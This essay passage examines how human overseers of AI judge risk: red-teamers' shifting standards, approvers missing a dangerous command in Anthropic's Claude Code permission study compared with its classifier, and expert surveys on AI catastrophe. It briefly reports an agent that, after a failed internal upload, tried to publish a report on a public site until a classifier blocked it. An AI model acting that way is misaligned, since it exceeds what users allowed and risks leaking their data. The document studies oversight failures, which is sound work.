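Testers may instead grow stricter as a model becomes safer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people widened their idea of a threat or an unethical act when clear examples became rare.

In their simplest task, participants saw dots ranging in colour from purple to blue, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and 6%, where it stayed until the thousandth dot. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who continued to see equal numbers from both ends did not change how they judged the dots.

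The same thing happened when students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In the task most like red-teaming, 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

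At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half of the students, that share fell in steps after the 96th proposal, until only about three of the last 72 were unethical. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a constant share did not. In further experiments with dots, the shift persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to be consistent. The shift was smaller but still present when the researchers promised $10 to the most consistent participants.

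Suppose a tester reads 1,000 answers from a model, of which 200 are clearly harmful and another 200 are borderline. The tester reports all the clearly harmful answers and 30% of the borderline ones, for a total of 260. The developer then retrains the model, and the clearly harmful answers drop to 20 while the borderline ones stay at 200. By the old standard, the tester would now report 80 answers, a fall of 69%. If the tester has become stricter and reports half of the borderline answers, the total is 120. The developer would then see reports fall by 54%, although the clearly harmful answers fell by 90%.

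That is an overreaction by the tester's original standard, although that standard may have been too loose. It could still distort a developer's priorities, because the reports would include a growing share of mild cases. But it is no reason to think testers of safer models would dismiss a clearly dangerous answer once they had read it.

The effect also works in reverse. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% in a further experiment, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. A red-teamer who gets better at breaking a model, or who moves to a less safe one, also sees a rising share of harmful answers. Levari's results suggest that this tester would judge borderline answers more leniently, even without becoming emotionally numb.

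Applying the results to red-teamers still requires some caution. The students answered yes or no in a single session, with no written criteria and no colleagues to consult. They also had no control over what appeared next, whereas red-teamers choose their attacks and so affect how often the model fails. People searching for targets also tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe as the opposite of the widening in Levari's task. Which tendency prevails may depend on whether the tester is judging a single answer or searching a long transcript for one bad line.

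### Stress, hotel rooms and Beatles CDs

Stress might affect how people respond to numbers, as well as how severe they think a single harm is. Li, Liu and Li (2019), in *Frozen by stress*, asked online volunteers in the United States how stressed they had felt in the past month and compared this with their sensitivity to quantity. In the first study, 174 people rated how expensive a hotel room was at $138 and at $344. People who reported more stress saw less difference between the two prices.

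In the second study, 248 people said how much they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. Those with less stress offered an average of $48 for five and $59 for ten, while those with more stress offered $56 and $58. The exponent b was 0.29 for the less stressed group and 0.06 for the more stressed group, both far below the value of 1 that would mean offers rose in proportion to the number of CDs.

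This finding, even combined with the high rates of distress among moderators, does not show that harmful material makes overseers neglect scale. The researchers measured stress but did not cause it, so something else about the stressed volunteers could explain their answers. The stressed group also offered about as much as the others for ten CDs and more for five, so its response was flat because it valued the small quantity highly. Shoppers can also offer little more for ten CDs than for five because five are enough, just as they can have enough bird protection. At most, the two studies are a reason to test how stressed overseers respond to numbers of victims.

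### How to measure a red-teamer's drift

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks over time how severely AI red-teamers judge the same kinds of harm. The nearest long-term research concerns health. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, for example, followed moderators for 18 months and measured their self-reported well-being.

Researchers could test whether exposure dulls judgment by asking new red-teamers to rate a set of model answers, ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous, before they see any other harmful material. The red-teamers would then rate matched sets after one, three, six and twelve months. Each set would use new wording so that they weren't rereading familiar text, and people new to the work would confirm that the sets were equally severe. The researchers would hide these answers among ordinary work so that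 the red-teamers didn't take special care over them.

If red-teamers' scores fall over time, the cause could be tiredness rather than judgment dulled by exposure. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled text in successive batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. To separate tiredness from dulling, researchers could randomly assign some red-teamers to work on self-harm material and others on violent extremism, then have everyone rate both. Tiredness should affect both sets of ratings, whereas dulling should mainly affect ratings of the subject each person works on.

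Researchers would also need to vary how common harmful answers were just before each test. If a tester's standard depends on the recent mix, as in Levari's experiments, it should become stricter after a batch with few harmful answers and more lenient after a batch with many. If it depends on total exposure, the latest batch should matter much less. Asking testers separately how much each answer upset them would show whether their judgments change along with their feelings.

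A study would have to keep testing people after they leave the job, because if the most sensitive red-teamers quit, the average score of those who remain will fall even if no individual has changed.

The study would have to be large or ask for many ratings from each person, because moral judgments vary a good deal anyway. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, about half gave a different rating the second time, and those who changed moved by nearly two points on a seven-point scale. Researchers would need about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the headline study's (dz = 0.12). More ratings from each person would reduce the noise and the number of people needed, but several companies would probably still have to pool their red teams.

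Each round could also test for scope neglect, as with raters, by varying how many users a fault had reached. If red-teamers had become less sensitive to scale, the gap in urgency between faults that reached few users and faults that reached many would shrink over the year. They could lower all their severity scores without changing that gap.

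## Approvers: one dangerous command among many routine requests

Unlike red-teamers, who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, people who supervise an AI agent mostly see harmless requests and have to spot the rare dangerous one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how well people did this in a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The people tested were doing an overseer's job, though in a staged setting. The research that may explain the results comes mainly from students who searched pictures or chose between small gambles, and from a few studies of professionals.

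### One swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

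Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

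The testers added little as a backup to the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% through.

A high approval rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of carelessness. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. But if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Users who refuse 3% would be refusing thirty times as many requests as necessary, and could still be missing most of the dangerous ones. The experiment is better evidence because it shows whether people refuse the dangerous command.

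Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Somebody else's code

The testers had less to lose than most users, because they were not working on their own projects. Some may have read the command and approved it because they didn't mind what happened to a test environment. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

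Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and they might have approved it whenever it appeared.

Anthropic published the study to justify making the automated mode the default. The company had a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who use that mode complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison also favoured the classifier, because a dangerous command swapped in at random is less likely to follow a user's remark that could be mistaken for permission. In Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,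 the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and those who approve by hand may be doing different work.

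These objections make the exact figures doubtful, but the errors would have to be very large for manual approval to work well. If real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them. However, the earlier article calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action thoroughly, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

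The study measured whether approvers notice a danger, not how much weight they give to large harms. It didn't vary how many people a command would hurt, and Anthropic doesn't report whether testers refused the worst commands more often. Failing to notice a danger can still harm many people, since one approved command can delete a database that thousands rely on.

### Looking for what is rarely there

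Airport screeners and radiologists also look for something dangerous among many harmless cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect.

People who miss a rare target have sometimes seen it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to find a tool among other objects. As tools went from appearing in 50% of displays to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31%. A second group could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. Many of their errors had been slips, made because they were used to answering "no" and did so too fast. An approver who has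 pressed "yes" fifty times may make the same slip. An undo button would help only if the approver had read the command and the damage was reversible.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe put the same cancer cases into mammographers' ordinary work, where cancer was rare, and into a test where it was common. The mammographers missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the test. Carnegie Mellon University reported that people doing simulated camera surveillance missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

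Some dangers are much rarer than the 1% or 2% in these laboratory tasks. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

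Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity greatly raised people's decision threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they say that a target is there. It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from everything else. The size of the threshold shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

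The shift was also larger when researchers told people after every display whether they had been right. This may help explain why rarity made people widen their standard in Levari's experiments with dots and research proposals but makes searchers miss more targets. People who rarely see a clear case may start to doubt their standard and widen it if they get no feedback, whereas those who get feedback learn that "no" is nearly always correct.

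Approvers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. But when approved commands repeatedly run without visible trouble, approvers could take that as feedback that "yes" was correct.

Rarity can't fully explain Anthropic's result. A tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 ordinary prompts faced a prevalence of about 2%, the same as in Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition. Their participants missed 31% of targets, whereas the testers missed about 95%. Those participants knew what they were looking for and that their task was to find it, while the testers were doing a coding job that the prompts interrupted.

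### What fifty safe requests teach

People can also conclude from experience that looking is not worth the trouble. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between gambles for small sums. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half had two buttons, one for each gamble. Pressing a button showed a random outcome from its gamble, and students could press both as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for money.

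One of the six problems resembles an approver's choice between the steady nuisance of checking every command and the risk of a rare disaster. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The risk was taken by 36% of students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. In the second group, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its true rate took the risk, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often.

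Much of this comes from small samples. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous, and 1,000 approvers each examine 50 requests carefully. About 605 of them will see no dangerous request (0.99 to the power 50 is 0.605), 306 will see one and 89 will see more. If they go only by what they have seen, the 605 will put the risk at zero and the rest will put it at 2% or more, at least double the true rate. The average estimate is correct, but most approvers underestimate the risk, and that majority grows as the danger becomes rarer.

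People also stop sampling early. Hertwig's students pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of the time they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. They also seemed to rely more on recent draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so relying on recent ones usually leads people to give it less weight, though just after a disaster they would give it more.

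Later studies support the main finding. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices. When one option was safe and the other risky, people's choices differed by about 20 percentage points depending on whether they read the odds or learned them by sampling. Small samples were the largest cause, and in 36% of cases people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. The gap remained when researchers almost eliminated sampling error, so something else must contribute too.

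By the rule of three, fifty safe requests rule out only a rate of dangerous requests above about 6%, but an approver may still feel they have shown that the agent is harmless. Developers also know from other sources that a command can wipe a disk. But their experience can be more reassuring than the students' was, because the students always saw what a button did, while a developer who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out.

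About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Neither the rarity of dangerous commands nor a run of safe requests within the session explains this. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from their previous work, or may never have thought of the prompts as something to read.

### Planted threats and practice bursts

Telling people that a rare target matters does not seem to be enough. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect. Researchers have tried making people wait before they answer, filming them as they search, and showing them which parts of the picture they missed, but none of these removed the effect. Results for adding a second searcher are mixed. Motivation may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected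 rare targets better when rewards were unequal, though prevalence mattered more than reward.

The best-supported remedy is to make targets temporarily common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. The benefit continued when targets became rare again, but false alarms also rose.

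Airports use a related method called threat image projection, which adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airports that adopted it detected more threats than those that did not, but that the performance data are classified. They ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters, and mixed extra displays containing a known target in with the real ones.

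The extra displays only helped students find targets like the ones in those displays. In one experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. One letter appeared in 80% of the extra displays, and detection of that letter in the real displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, a letter that never appeared in the extra displays was no easier to find. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been seeing most, which explains the difference.

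An employer could plant harmless copies of dangerous commands among an agent's real requests and reveal each one after the approver answers. If Becker's results carry over, planted deletions would make approvers better at catching deletions but might not help them much with a command that publishes private data. Becker and colleagues used at least one extra display for every five real ones. At that rate, someone with 100 real requests a day would also have to answer at least 20 fake ones. Planting commands may not work better than simpler methods, either. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

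It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Wolfe's bursts helped in the searches that followed, and Becker and colleagues measured detection while the extra displays were still appearing. Neither result shows that an approver would still be more alert a month after the test items stopped. If the items work by making danger seem common, as Becker and colleagues think, the effect should fade as people learn that danger is rare again, and employers would have to keep planting test items.

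### Why people question plans

Claude Code can also show users a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, but it didn't test why the rates differ.

Part of the difference may come from ordinary disagreements about the work rather than from scrutiny. Users can reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes too long, and the 39% includes those rejections. People have less to disagree with when a permission request covers one step of a job they have already agreed to.

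Users may also read plans more carefully because plans often need changing. If a user has a 39% chance of rejecting each plan, the chance of accepting ten in a row is less than 1%. For permission requests, with a 3% rejection rate, it is 74%. Nearly everyone who reads ten plans therefore learns that reading them is worthwhile, while most people who read ten requests learn that it isn't. In laboratory terms, people reading plans are searching for a more common target than people reading commands, whose target is rare.

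The consequences of refusing and the clarity of the request probably matter too. Rejecting a plan can save hours of wasted work, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way. A plain-language plan is also easier to judge than a line of code with an unfamiliar option.

A direct comparison would show some users a dangerous step as part of a plan and others the same step as a single request. Even if people caught it more often in the plan, reviewing plans could not replace checking actions, because agents take steps they didn't plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. Even a careful reviewer would have had no reason to reject a plan that listed only the internal upload.

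## Experts: estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe

An approver who has seen fifty harmless commands has a small sample to go on, but experts who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have none. They have to reason from lesser incidents, trends in what models can do, and arguments about what could go wrong. Many of them put the chance far above zero, which suggests that people don't simply overlook large harms they have never seen. But most of these experts are not overseers, and a high estimate doesn't necessarily change what anyone does.

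### Five levels of harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered or joined through professional networks. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the results mostly reflect the views of people who study AI risk or advise on it, not people who approve models.

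The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The team described the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three.

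| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
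| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%. In a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures, the estimates for these two risks fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

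Saeri and colleagues also rank the risks by average severity, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. False information scores 3.44, almost the same as dangerous capabilities at 3.49, although the experts gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The average does not reflect the difference in the chance of catastrophe because every step on the scale counts equally. Moving one percentage point of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the average by 0.01, and so does moving one from "negligible" to "minor". But the first shift adds at least $900 million to the expected loss, while the second adds at most $10,000. Anyone who sets priorities by the average will therefore respond to scale less than the experts' estimates justify.

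The top level has no upper limit either, so a million deaths and human extinction count the same.

### Reasons to doubt the 10%

These results don't fit well with a simple claim that people who judge AI underrate large harms. If anything, the estimates may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each participant rated the risks in their own specialty. The survey's format could also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might start with about 20 for each, which would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%.

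The published figures are averages, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 10.8%. The experts did disagree sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical precedent.

It is also unclear what kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss would count, and the financial loss is a much lower bar. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

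The 18 estimates also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they all depended on the same few events, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The survey didn't include a question about this, and Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated.

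### A high estimate without a strong response

The experts estimated harm, which is only one step in responding to it. Nobody asked them how much they would spend to prevent a catastrophe or whether they would block a release. The three risks each expert picked as most concerning only partly matched the severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. This may be partly because each expert could pick from all 24 risks but rated the severity of only some.

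Even experts who care as much as their estimates suggest may have no power to act. The panel gave most of the responsibility for reducing these risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety takes on all the disadvantages but shares the benefit with everyone. Its leaders could believe there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and still release a model because they expect a rival to release one anyway. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, says that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable. That is a judgment about how people should respond to the estimate, and the survey offers no evidence that they do respond that way.

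People who give a low estimate can still favor a fairly strong response. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100. Yet when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded compared with nuclear risk, since they gave nuclear risk the most when they imagined starting from nothing with $50 billion.

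### Disagreement that discussion didn't settle

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed widely on AI, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, so unfamiliarity with the other side's case probably doesn't explain the gap.

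The Forecasting Research Institute then gathered 22people already known to disagree about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These two groups also converged very little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The table compares some of the survey's medians with those from 2022. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Karger also explains this definition in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

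| Event caused by AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 (2022 forecast) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction by 2100 (2022 forecast) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow (2026 forecast) | 2% | – |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid (2026 forecast) | 10% | – |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (2026 forecast) | 62% | 70% |

The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about the smallest of these events, so they don't dismiss harm from AI altogether. The two groups disagreed in 2022 about whether that harm would reach an extreme scale.

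The Delphi estimates are much higher than the forecasts of catastrophe. In 2026, the median expert gave a catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030, even if progress is rapid. Most of the difference could come from the definitions, since the threshold for a catastrophe was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, and the Delphi threshold was one million.

The smaller event, any AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, makes a fairer comparison. Experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave each of 18 separate risks a chance of more than 10%, even though its threshold for deaths was far higher. This may be partly because the panel could count gradual damage, such as rising inequality or environmental harm, whereas the institute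 asked about an event. But the two groups of experts probably also disagree about the risks themselves.

### Why these forecasts are so hard to score

A single period without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence about which expert was right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If nothing happens, the second expert will have given that outcome a probability 1.11 times as high as the first did (0.999/0.9). At that rate, it would take 29 such periods in a row, or 145 years, to favour the second expert by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the first expert by 100 to 1, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

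For its long-range questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but they can still score well if they all make the same mistake.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 short-range ones had known answers by 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these overall, but both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had no significant link to how likely they thought a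 long-range disaster was, so it offers little help in choosing between the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13%.

### Fast progress and the risk of harm

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too low. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

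These were mistakes about what AI can do, but harm also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with which safeguards. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so large gains in capability haven't always had equally large consequences. Someone could have greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and still be right about the chance of a catastrophe, or even overestimate it.

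But the errors weaken any low estimate of harm that rests on slow progress. In the 2026 survey, the experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose those are the only two possibilities. Someone who accepts both medians and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If Todd's evidence raised that 20% to 80%, the overall risk should rise to 8.4%. This is a substantial change, though it depends entirely on the experts having the two conditional figures about right.

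### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million

Approvers who receive an estimate still have to decide how much a small probability matters. People tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn the odds from experience, but often too much when they read the odds. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered people a choice between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83% preferred the certain loss.

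In 1992, Kahneman and Tversky fitted a formula to such choices. For losses, a probability p gets the weight p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69). This gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%, and a 0.1% chance a weight of about 0.8%. People whose choices fit the formula overreact to both risks but respond too little to the difference between them, because a tenfold drop in the risk reduces its weight less than fivefold.

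The formula describes an average and may fit few individuals when the odds are very small. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Suppose half of a group bids nothing to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other half bids $2. The average bid of $1 suggests moderate caution about an expected loss of 40 cents, but nobody in the group bid that way. If approvers split in the same way, the decision on a model with a small chance of disaster could depend on which of them made it.

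Emotion may affect whether people dismiss an unlikely risk. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a reply to a journalist, a risk consultant writes that people dismiss such a risk when it arouses little outrage.

Very small probabilities are also hard to tell apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) asked people to judge the danger from a chemical plant. People who read that the chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000 saw about as much danger as those who read that it was 1 in a million. In the earlier example of dangerous drug answers, those two rates mean 10,000 and 1,000 harms a week. An approver who saw only one of these rates could easily react as if it were the other.

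The wording of a question can have an even larger effect on people's estimates. When the institute surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after reading examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The examples may have mattered as much as the format.

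### The case for overreaction

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein predicts the opposite of numbness. He argues that strong emotion makes people react to an outcome and neglect its probability. He draws on an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which the typical student offered to pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical student offered $1 and $18.

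People whose response is this flat can overreact to small chances and underreact to large ones. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about ten cents, so $7 is far too much. If $7 is right for the 1% chance, $10 is far too little for the 99% chance. An approver who responded this way to the chance of an AI catastrophe might demand extreme precautions when it was remote, then hardly tighten them as it became likely.

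In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) describes how people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, deadly and potentially catastrophic they seemed. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted it reduced and strictly regulated. When groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, whereas experts put it twentieth. An AI catastrophe has most of the qualities that arouse dread, so this research gives us good reason to expect the public to overreact.

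In the 2026 forecasts, members of the public gave an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a 35% chance by 2050, well below the 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. Dread might still make people respond strongly to a risk they consider unlikely, and a survey of probabilities can't detect that. None of the experiments on dread or small probabilities tested people who approve AI models, so they can't show whether approvers overreact or underreact.

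### Most of humanity, or all of it

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The study then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original puzzle, thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

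Most people disagreed with him. The table shows the share of participants who thought the last step was the greater one, in samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Different participants read different versions.

| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, with no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The same, but about zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
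| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long, happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

The majority answer isn't scope neglect if only the people who die count. In a world of eight billion, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the last 20% is 1.6 billion, so the first step kills four times as many people. The last step is the greater loss only if future generations also count. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^16 future lives, which would make the 6.4 billion negligible. But people needn't agree that creating happy lives makes the world better, and in an earlier sample of 183 Americans the average answer to that question was close to neutral.

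The effect of the reminder is better evidence of underreaction. The reminder was only that humanity could have a long future if it survived, which people presumably knew, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many of those who did not find extinction uniquely bad without the reminder had probably overlooked the argument about the future rather than rejected it.

Schubert and colleagues also found that people who work on reducing the risk of human extinction consistently judged extinction uniquely bad. An approver from that group and one from the general public could therefore disagree about whether to release a model even if both put its chance of ending humanity at 1 in 10,000.

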